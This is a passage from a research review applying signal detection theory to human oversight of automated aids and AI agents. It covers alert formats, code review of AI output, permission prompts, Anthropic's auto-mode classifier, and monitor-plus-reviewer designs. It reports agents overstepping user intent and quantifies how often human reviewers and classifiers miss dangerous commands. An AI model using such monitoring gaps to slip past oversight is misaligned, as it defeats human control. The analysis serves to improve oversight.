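| Pilots, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |

In the plant, the levels separated alerts that were nearly always right from alerts that were usually wrong, but for the pilots, the top level was no more trustworthy than an ordinary alert. The middle level was right about half the time, and since roughly half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, it gave pilots almost no information about whether to act. The designers had reserved it for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, just inside or outside the limit, which were the hardest cases to judge.

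At least in the first experiment, whether the pilots heard or saw the alert mattered more than how many levels it had. Their d' was 2.14 with the voice and 1.37 with the coloured border, although the border was easy to see from the tracking task. In the second experiment, where the alert had a lower threshold, d' was only slightly higher with the voice (3.41) than with the border (3.34), and the voice seemed to disrupt the tracking slightly.

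Access to the raw data also affects what a graded cue can contribute. A person who sees only the alarm has no other evidence to combine with it and can only decide which levels to act on, so a two-level alarm with a well-placed threshold would serve just as well. The later chemical plant experiment tested this with 59 participants who could not inspect the containers. People with a four-level alarm were better at telling faulty containers from sound ones than people with a low-threshold two-level alarm. But people with a higher-threshold two-level alarm did best and overlooked the fewest faults, even though their alarm missed more faults than the other alarms did.

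Most people with the four-level alarm simplified it. Ten of the 14 ignored nearly all of the weakest warnings, and half acted on nearly all of the stronger ones, as if they had an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Designers who add levels should expect some users to merge them.

A graded aid with a given sensitivity can make its definite answers more accurate only by setting its thresholds so that it gives fewer of them. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) examined this trade-off with a search task presented as medical diagnosis, in which the signal was an unusually distorted "cell" among other irregular shapes. All the aids had a d' of 2. The yes-or-no aid answered on every trial and was right 84% of the time. Three graded aids could also give an "uncertain" response, and their definite answers were right 90%, 94% and 96%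 of the time, respectively. If their thresholds were symmetrical, they would have given definite answers on about 81%, 62% and 50% of trials.

Every aid in Swanson's experiment improved detection. Graded aids tended to help more, but the difference was not significant. Swanson also cites a baggage-screening experiment by McCarley (2009) in which people were more willing to use a graded aid than a yes-or-no aid, and preferred graded aids that gave a definite answer more often.

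Telling people in advance how often an aid's alerts are right is a different intervention, because the information is the same for every case. Schuler tested this with people who looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. Those given the information adjusted their behaviour to the aid slightly faster than the others. The effect was probably small because feedback after every trial let everyone learn the aid's accuracy. Operators who rarely find out whether an alert was right might benefit more.

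Together, the experiments suggest that people can use graded evidence to decide whether to act, check or carry on with something else. They seem much worse at using it to adjust their own reading of an ambiguous image. No experiment has tested this difference directly by giving the same people the same aid for both purposes.

### Cues that mark a location

A frame around part of an X-ray image shows where the suspected threat is, which a confidence rating for the whole bag can't do. If the display says only "threat" and the screener searches the image without finding a knife, the screener can't tell whether the aid is wrong or the search failed. With a frame, the screener knows which shape to examine and can often tell quickly whether it is a knife.

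Goh (2005), in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared direct and indirect cues in simulated luggage screening. A direct cue drew a green circle around a possible target, and an indirect cue drew a green border around the whole image. People used the direct cue more appropriately. They also benefited more from the direct cue when it was more reliable, but reliability made little difference with the indirect cue.

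Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, examined where this advantage comes from. Sixty people looked for knives in images of bags shown for 0.25 to 3 seconds. They worked unaided, with a cue that marked a location, and with a cue that gave a "stop" or "pass" recommendation. When the aids were right 90% of the time, both raised sensitivity, but the location cue raised it more. When they were right 60% of the time, the benefit disappeared.

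People become more accurate the longer they look at an image, until their accuracy levels off. Liechty estimated the level at which each person's accuracy settled and how quickly they approached it. The location cue raised that level compared with unaided search but did not change how quickly people approached it. Liechty suggests that people used the cue to check their decision within a small area. This would explain why a location cue can help where a number does not. The operator has less of the image to inspect and doesn't have to work out how much weight to give the aid.

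In other tasks, location cues mainly save time. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a simple model in which people inspect objects one by one and stop when they find the target. With N objects, t seconds to inspect each, and a seconds to make a response, the expected times are

target present: a + t × N/2

target absent: a + t × N

target present and correctly cued: a + t

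With 20 objects and a quarter of a second for each, finding a target takes 2.5 seconds on average and confirming that there is no target takes 5 seconds, plus response time. A correct cue reduces the search to a quarter of a second. The search is shorter only because the searcher skips the other objects, which could include a second target.

Warden tested for this danger on a wide desktop display, with an augmented-reality headset and in a moving virtual scene. Participants looked for a routine target, which the aid often cued, and for a less expected but more important target, which it never cued. Cues made searches more efficient on all three displays. But participants tended to follow cues that pointed to the wrong object, and there was a trend towards missing the important uncued target.

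A trend is weak evidence that location cues draw attention away from everything else, but it fits the earlier concern that breast screening readers may stop searching after examining the marked areas.

A headset can display only part of a scene, so some searches call for two cues at once. In one experiment, Warden found the greatest benefit from combining a cue that showed the target's general direction with one that marked its exact position. The combination also made people slightly more likely to follow a wrong cue.

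Location cues also helped people learn to search for themselves in Goh's experiment. In a second session without an aid, participants who had used one in the first session outperformed those who had always worked alone. The advantage was greatest after the more reliable direct cue. Eye tracking showed that people with this cue had spent more time looking at the targets, so they may have learned to recognise them. The participants were novices still learning what the targets looked like, so the result is little evidence about whether experienced screeners lose a skill they already have.

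### Evidence without a recommendation

Every format so far includes a judgment by the aid, but an aid could also organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the operator. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared both kinds of design in an online experiment with 290 people in Britain. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and participants judged whether the words contained a particular theme, which served as the signal. The researchers selected the AI's output from GPT-4 responses so that it was right 70% of the time.

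The first group had no AI. The second saw a yes-or-no recommendation, the third also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the fourth saw the recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

| Design | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
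|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration | −0.21 |
| Evidence only | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three designs with a recommendation made people more willing to report a theme. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also became more liberal between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, while the evidence-only group and the group without AI did not. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their criterion was no different. (They were members of the public, so this is not a test of professional expertise.)

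Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because a researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed it. They recommend designs that keep people's standard of evidence stable. The shift is real, but it is less clear whether it is an error. The estimated criterion without AI was very conservative, at 1.16. If d' were 1, a person with that criterion would find about 25% of the themes and wrongly report a theme in about 5% of the puzzles without one. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise those figures to about 37% and 9%. If there were equal numbers of each kind of puzzle and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the person would make fewer mistakes after the shift. In a forensic investigation, where a false alarm may mean accusing an innocent person, the same shift could be unacceptable.

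People who receive informative advice should also adjust their criterion to each recommendation rather than keep it stable, because the best criterion after a "signal" recommendation differs from the best one after "no signal". A single criterion calculated over all the puzzles combines both cases, so it cannot show whether people adjusted by the right amount after each kind of recommendation.

The advantage of the evidence-only design is less certain than it may look in the table. Its effect differs from the plain recommendation's by 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. If a comparison between those two groups is about as precise as these estimates, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The contrast with the group that also saw explanations is much stronger. Because each person did only ten puzzles in each phase, the experiment may also have missed moderate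 differences in d'.

People spent nearly 70% longer on each puzzle with the evidence-only design than with the plain recommendation, an average of 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9. The evidence-only group's d' improved more than any other group's between the two phases, perhaps because working through the evidence taught them something about the puzzles. A workplace would have to decide whether the design is worth the extra time.

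### Explanations

In Benk and Miller's experiment, adding an explanation produced the largest shift towards reporting a theme but did not significantly improve people's ability to tell real themes from false ones. Designers often hope that an explanation will help people notice when an aid is wrong. Participants may instead have treated it as further evidence for the recommendation, although it came from the same AI and the same 16 words. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

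Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit from showing people more of the reasoning behind an aid's advice. They varied how much reasoning the aid showed and whether it estimated its accuracy on each case. When it showed more reasoning, people used it more accurately and reached correct decisions faster.

The two results may be compatible, because explanations differ in what they allow a person to check. An operator can check "The gauge is above its limit" against the raw data. An argument that four words could belong together may sound convincing whether or not the puzzle's author intended the theme. A location cue resembles the first kind, and its success in luggage screening suggests that an explanation helps most when the operator can quickly compare it with the raw data. Testing this would require an experiment that varied how easy the explanations were to check while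 keeping the aid's accuracy the same.

### Judging before seeing the cue

Operators who must record their own judgment before they see the cue cannot use the aid's answer to skip the search. Whether the cue or the raw data comes first seems to make little difference to dependence by itself, as the baggage-screening experiments in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance* found. Bartlett and McCarley also cite an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues (2006) in which people depended on an aid about equally in either order.

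Those experiments varied when people saw the cue, not whether they first had to commit to an answer. Recent medical studies have collected answers before showing advice, but mainly to measure the advice's effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback made participants less accurate even though they had already interpreted each X-ray, so committing to an answer did not fully protect them. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's decision from the start, so it cannot show whether committing gave any protection. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the unaided and aided answers were at least two weeks apart, which was too long for the first answer to act as a commitment.

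Answering first could also make under-reliance worse. People who have already answered "clear" may be reluctant to change their minds, even when the aid is much more accurate than they are. Answering first would therefore be a poor choice in tasks like the speckled-image one, where people already gave the aid too little weight, but it might be worthwhile in tasks where they tend to skip the search.

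A yes-or-no first answer leaves out the strength of the operator's evidence, just as a yes-or-no cue leaves out the strength of the aid's. In the earlier worked example, if the final decision uses only these two answers, the best rule is always to side with the aid, which leaves 67 mistakes per 1,000. An operator who can still use an impression of the image could make as few as 51. A procedure that asks for a judgment first should therefore also ask how confident the operator is, or let the operator look at the image again before deciding.

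## People checking the work of AI assistants

A programmer asks an AI assistant for a function, reads the code and decides whether to use it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating this kind of oversight as signal detection. The signal is a faulty output or action, and the operator is the person reviewing it. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, and the criterion is how readily they object. The aid is anything that flags possible faults, such as an automated test, a warning or a second AI model.

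| | Baggage screening | Reviewing AI-written code | Approving an AI system's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A knife | A defect | A harmful or unauthorised action |
| Raw data | The X-ray image | The code and what it does when run | The command and what it would change |
| Aid | A threat detector | Automated tests | A program that flags risky commands |
| False alarm | A needless search | Rejecting correct code | Refusing a harmless action |

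Langer and colleagues extend signal detection to unfair outputs. Someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can score how well a reviewer catches unfair decisions.

Scoring also has to cover both missed errors and correct statements that people wrongly change. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people work with AI, points out that counting only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, since someone who rejected everything would get full marks. A test can correct for this by including true but surprising statements among the errors and counting how many of the true statements people wrongly change. Several prominent results on AI oversight lack that second count.

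### Where the comparison weakens

An X-ray image shows what is in the bag even if the threat detector is broken, but an AI assistant often produces the material that a reviewer would use to check its work. It may write the code, the explanation of the code and the tests. If it misread the request, all three can contain the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the code is right. The reviewer can still get some independent evidence by comparing the code with the original request and running it on inputs they choose themselves, but this takes effort.

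The errors also look plausible. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. An AI model wrote a line of code to check the function's answers. The line works on most lists, but it skips every pair of equal values to avoid comparing a number with itself. It therefore misses separate entries that are equal, even though the difference between them is zero.

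A reviewer has to work out what could be wrong before looking for it, whereas a screener already knows roughly what a knife looks like. Reviewers also get less feedback than participants in the speckled-image experiments, who learned after every trial whether they had been right. A programmer who accepts a subtle defect may not hear of it for months, and one who rejects good code may never find out. What reviewers learn can also go out of date, because AI systems change. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list changes in a model's effectiveness over time among the challenges that set AI oversight apart.

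Reading finished code from an AI assistant resembles the item-by-item task from the experiments. Approving an assistant's actions while doing other work is closer to the supervisory task, in which operators tend to miss failures.

### Silent defects in AI-written code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program directly. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks and defective in four. In two of the defective solutions, an automated check failed and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, the defect was silent, meaning the check passed. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

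In one task, the program had to total each customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. The rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. When participants failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and they were almost as confident as when they succeeded.

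The automated check produced misses but no false alarms. All the code that failed it was defective, but so was half the code that passed, so a pass warranted little reliance. Participants couldn't have known that proportion, but they knew the check was limited, and some still treated a pass as proof. One recalled that when the check and the test cases passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." This is reliance in Meyer's narrow sense of trusting an aid when it raises no alarm.

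Few participants simply failed to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

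Complacency best describes the six tasks with no extra check. Divided attention can't explain the rest, since participants had no second task. Asking the agent to check itself is closer to automation bias, because it replaces the reviewer's own search for evidence. Lack of skill also mattered, although the groups were small. The six beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

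Between the rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had worked. In the second round they were no more likely to make extra checks, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of this improvement. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. This suggests that spending more time helps, though repairing a defect also takes time.

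Seeing the agent fail visibly may have made people more careful for a short while. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people and is suspiciously low. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round, so detection should have returned to about that level if the extra caution had merely worn off. Chance or harder tasks probably exaggerated the contrast, although it remained significant after an adjustment for task difficulty.

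The study does not report how often participants rejected correct code. Participants could not have scored well simply by distrusting all the code, since they had to find the defect and repair it, but the results do not show how much time a more suspicious reviewer would waste or how much good code they would reject.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Both posts promote a feature that replaces most prompts with a classifier, an AI model that judges each action and blocks the risky ones. The second post, from August, defends Anthropic's decision to make that feature the default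 for most subscribers.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate isn't enough to show it. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 permission requests, 20 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer might reject all 20, along with 280 harmless actions they don't want, and so approve 97%. An inattentive reviewer who rejects 300 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would probably catch at most one dangerous request. A reviewer who rejected only the 20 dangerous requests would approve 99.8%.

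The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. People may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer unwanted commands, or different users may have been answering the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and the approval rate doesn't cover those users. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they overlook.

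Some approvals may occur because the prompt gives too little information for anyone to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, typically one that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything the script contains, and even an attentive reviewer who sees only the script's name has almost no raw data to check.

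### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then ran its classifier on the same commands. The company's totals imply the following breakdown.

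| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline could be habituation or an ordinary vigilance decrement, but Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. If fast workers reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones, some of the decline could come from a change in who was still answering.

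A hit rate of 13.6% is strikingly low for clearly dangerous commands. People would probably catch more on their own machines, though, since the testers were working on someone else's code and a mistake would not have harmed them. Approving quickly might even have been sensible, by Moray's argument about rare checking.

Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier in this test, so neither one's sensitivity (d') can be calculated. The testers' d' was about 0.8 if they rejected 3% of safe commands, as ordinary users reject 3% of all commands, and zero if they rejected 13.6%. According to the earlier post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, which would put its d' near 3.9 if the same rate held here. No plausible false rejection rate would close the gap between the classifier and the testers.

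The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed. They caught only six, because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap. An AI model graded the harm. The classifier did worse on some real cases than in the test with the paid testers. In the earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent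 had gone further than its user intended. Anthropic wrote then that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and in its August post it still recommended human review for high-stakes changes.

### Studies that count both kinds of mistake

Three other studies from 2026 measured how often people rejected faulty items and how often they rejected good ones. Kaufman and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Each programmer judged ten assertions, five of which were incorrect.

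The other two studies concern actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, and some were harmful only because of earlier steps. For example, a user allows an agent to send summary totals to an auditor. The agent puts the raw invoices in a file with an innocent name, then asks to send that file. One group saw a short description of the action, a second saw its exact details, and a third saw those details plus the user's instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged to show what the action would bring about.

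Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who did not work in software. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions by an agent managing a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

The last two columns follow from the reported rates. Pooling people with different habits makes them approximate.

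| | Faulty items rejected | Good items rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers judging assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | +0.33 |
| Agent requests, short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | +0.75 |
| Agent requests, exact details | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | +0.56 |
| Agent requests, full log | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | +0.35 |
| Agent requests, arranged by consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | +0.19 |
| Simulated day | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | +0.66 |

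Every criterion is conservative, so people leaned towards accepting the AI's work. This bias did the programmers little harm. With a d' of 0.6, they were right about 62% of the time, and a neutral criterion would have improved this by less than one percentage point. They had trouble distinguishing correct assertions from incorrect ones, so telling them to be more suspicious would mainly have replaced misses with false alarms. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment, at roughly 4 out of 5.

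In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, better information made people both better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and more willing to reject requests. The fourth group caught 31 percentage points more unsafe requests than the first. If it had been as reluctant as the first group to reject safe requests, it would still have caught about 65% of the unsafe ones, so roughly 20 of those points came from better discrimination. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the difference between the last two groups, who had the same facts, was small enough to be due to chance.

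Unsafe requests are far rarer in ordinary use, so a sensible reviewer would object less readily there. A reviewer with the first group's d' who refused only 1% of safe requests would catch about 14% of unsafe ones, close to the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks are too different to conclude much from this similarity, but the calculation shows that people with moderate sensitivity to unsafe requests can still have a very low hit rate if they strongly expect the next request to be harmless.

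Yan's results depend on what counts as a signal. Of the people who reviewed each action separately, 88% let the agent phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many participants may have welcomed the call. Excluding it raises the share of unrequested actions that people blocked from 60% to 68%. The standard for authorisation has to be chosen, much as Langer and colleagues describe for fairness.

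### Doubting the assistant or oneself

A reviewer may also need to notice that a whole system has stopped working properly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten sounds, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three.

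Participants in this experiment made both errors found in the laboratory literature, relying on the AI too little at first and too much as it got worse. In the first block they were right 81% of the time with the AI's help, but would have done better by copying its answers. As the AI got worse, they overruled some of its mistakes, but not enough. By the last block their accuracy had fallen to 58%, below what people achieved before seeing its answers. Recording their own judgment first, as half the participants had to do, did not protect them. This group scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

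Nobody told participants which answers were wrong, but how often they disagreed with the AI was a clue. A physician who is right about 75% of the time alone should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about a quarter of the sounds, and with one that is always wrong on three quarters. In a block of ten, that means seven or eight disagreements instead of two or three. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

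Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. Doubting themselves would be reasonable at first, because an AI with 96% accuracy would be right in about 89% of its disagreements with this physician. It becomes a mistake once the disagreements are too frequent for the advertised accuracy to be true. The last block is harder to interpret because the researchers also mismatched its sound and picture as a further sign of malfunction.

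The direction of an error may also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI. A list marked each answer right or wrong, so teachers could see that the fair grade was either 8, which made the 5 too harsh, or 2, which made it too generous. When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI settled on grades 0.3 points further from the fair one than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the label made no reliable difference. This is fairly clear evidence of over-reliance on the harsh grades, because teachers had conclusive evidence of the fair grade in front of them. But the experiment included no correct grades, so it can't show whether the label also affected how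 often teachers changed a fair grade.

### Aids for the reviewer

An aid could point out an assistant's mistakes to people who have trouble spotting them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), displaying an AI's uncertainty did not help people who used it to answer difficult medical questions. They were right 65.7% of the time without uncertainty cues and between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time with three versions of the cues, a difference that was not significant. Kaufman and colleagues found that explanations of the assertions gave programmers no overall benefit either. Poor explanations made the programmers less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did.

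A second AI model can be a much more sensitive detector, but it has its own criterion for reporting an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always in view, and the models caught at least 99% of the errors. The study also varied how much the recommending model said about the steps it had supposedly taken. Longer accounts made some reviewing models reject more *correct* recommendations, in the worst case 96% instead of 58%, while two of the five hardly changed. The longer accounts did not lead the models to accept more errors, so a test that counted only the errors caught would have rated all five as nearly perfect.

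The same shift appears in code review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they had only to give a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs either way. If 5% of programs were faulty, about two thirds of the rejections would be false in the first case and three quarters in the second. A programmer who received them would be in much the same position as the baggage screeners who dismissed half of the true alarms on bare explosives. (Many of the supposedly false rejections concerned programs with real defects that the labels had missed, so the true rates are lower.)

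Anthropic's classifier uses two stages to reduce false alarms. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overreach. A slower second stage re-examines the actions the first one flags, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. A false alarm is also less disruptive here than with older aids. The agent receives the block and usually tries a safer route, and the user hears about it only if the agent makes no progress or needs permission.

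An aid can also decide the easy cases and leave the rest to a person. In another of Yan's groups, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. This raised the share of unrequested actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%. For someone with a d' of 1.8 who knew this, the best criterion would move about 0.7 standard deviations towards refusal. The participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, no more than the 60% blocked by people who judged all 18. Both groups saw the same description of each action, so users could not tell from the descriptions that a prompt was now more likely to be one they should refuse.

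## Designing and testing human oversight of AI assistants

Sending people fewer prompts did not improve detection in Yan's experiment. To improve oversight, teams can instead try protecting reviewers' time, changing how readily a monitor flags actions, planting faults, rotating reviewers, or blocking suspicious actions automatically and letting people appeal.

In the table, "direct" means someone tested the measure with people overseeing AI assistants. "Extrapolated" means the evidence comes from other tasks, mostly with older automation.

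| Measure | Evidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Direct, from one small experiment | No gain in detection |
| Protected time for reviewers | Extrapolated | People tend to miss more under heavy load |
| Lower flagging threshold | Extrapolated | The monitor misses less, but people may dismiss more flags |
| Planted faults | Direct as a measurement, extrapolated as a remedy | Good for measuring detection, unproven for improving it |
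| Rotation and breaks | Extrapolated | Less distress, little sign of better detection |
| Automatic blocking with human appeal | Direct for the blocking only | Blocks far more dangerous commands than human reviewers do |

### A monitor and a reviewer

To illustrate what these measures can change, suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An automated monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and 495 of the harmless ones. A reviewer examines the flagged actions, stops 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewer also happens to catch one of the ten harmful actions the monitor missed.

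| | Block every flag | Let the reviewer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 90 | 73 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 27 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 495 | about 50 |
| d' | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| c | +0.18 | +0.98 |

The monitor and reviewer together miss nearly three times as many harmful actions as the monitor alone, but their d' is higher because they stop only a tenth as many harmless actions.

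When misses do serious harm, d' is the wrong measure for deciding whether to use a reviewer. The reviewer prevents about 445 needless stops but lets through 17 more harmful actions, so the review is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than about 26 times as bad as a needless stop. That might be true of an unwanted calendar entry, but not of deleting a company's customer records.

The higher d' is still useful because it suggests that a better policy is available. Among the flagged actions, the reviewer has a d' of about 2.1 and a slightly conservative criterion. By the formula for the best cutoff, that criterion is right only if a harmful action is about 3.5 times as bad as a needless stop. If it is 50 times as bad, the reviewer should stop anything that looks even slightly suspicious, which would mean about 98% of the flagged harmful actions and 49% of the flagged harmless ones.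 This would stop about 89 harmful actions and 243 harmless ones, which is better than blocking every flagged action, since that would stop only one more harmful action but some 250 more harmless ones. The reviewer can therefore tell harmful actions from harmless ones well enough, but needs a different criterion.

### Prompts, time and the flagging threshold

The monitor reduces the reviewer's work from 10,000 actions to 585 and raises the share of harmful actions from 1% to 15%. A reviewer who knows this should object more readily than one who sees every action, but Yan's participants did not, perhaps because they had too little time to learn. In an experiment from *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis on airport screening, 71 professional screeners took two one-hour tests. One image in eight contained a threat in one test, and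 one in two did in the other. The researchers told the screeners these proportions, but the screeners' criteria still took about 20 minutes to adjust. Someone who answers only ten prompts gets far less experience. Fewer prompts might therefore help people who work with a filter for weeks, but Yan's experiment could not show this.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also want to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgment. They suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review as a batch. This could expose harm that emerges only over several steps. Hossain and colleagues' participants caught such harm more often when they saw the full log. But Mitchell and colleagues' position paper does not test the measures it proposes.

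Fewer prompts help only if reviewers can spend the saved time on the remaining prompts. A reviewer with 585 flags and an eight-hour day has 49 seconds for each. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four small workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers were exploring what reviewers need and did not measure how many errors participants caught.

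CASRA (2018) describes a study in which airport screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The thesis on airport screening reports a similar pattern from a four-month field study of 22 screeners, who could work for up to an hour at a time. Their hit rate fell as the session went on when they had many images to judge per minute, but stayed stable when the load was low or average. (The printed coefficient for this effect has the opposite sign from the description, so the result needs checking.) Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists followed an AI's estimates more closely during a ten-second countdown, which also suggests that hurried people check less.

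A team could reasonably limit how many flags a reviewer handles per hour. But baggage screeners take seconds over an image, while a reviewer may need several minutes to work out what a script does, so the team can't use the airport data to set the limit.

If the designer of the monitor in the worked case lowered its flagging threshold until it flagged 95 of the harmful actions, it would also flag about 990 harmless ones, and the reviewer would have 27 seconds for each of the 1,085 flags. If the reviewer's hit rate stayed at 80%, the reviewer would stop 76 harmful actions instead of 72. That gain of four disappears if the heavier load and the larger share of false flags reduce the hit rate to 76%.

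Such a small drop seems quite likely, because someone who reviews an agent's commands out of context is probably more like the baggage screeners who dismissed true alarms than the air traffic controllers who were already watching the traffic. A team that wants to lower its threshold should therefore first add reviewers or reduce the time it takes to review each flag.

### Planted faults

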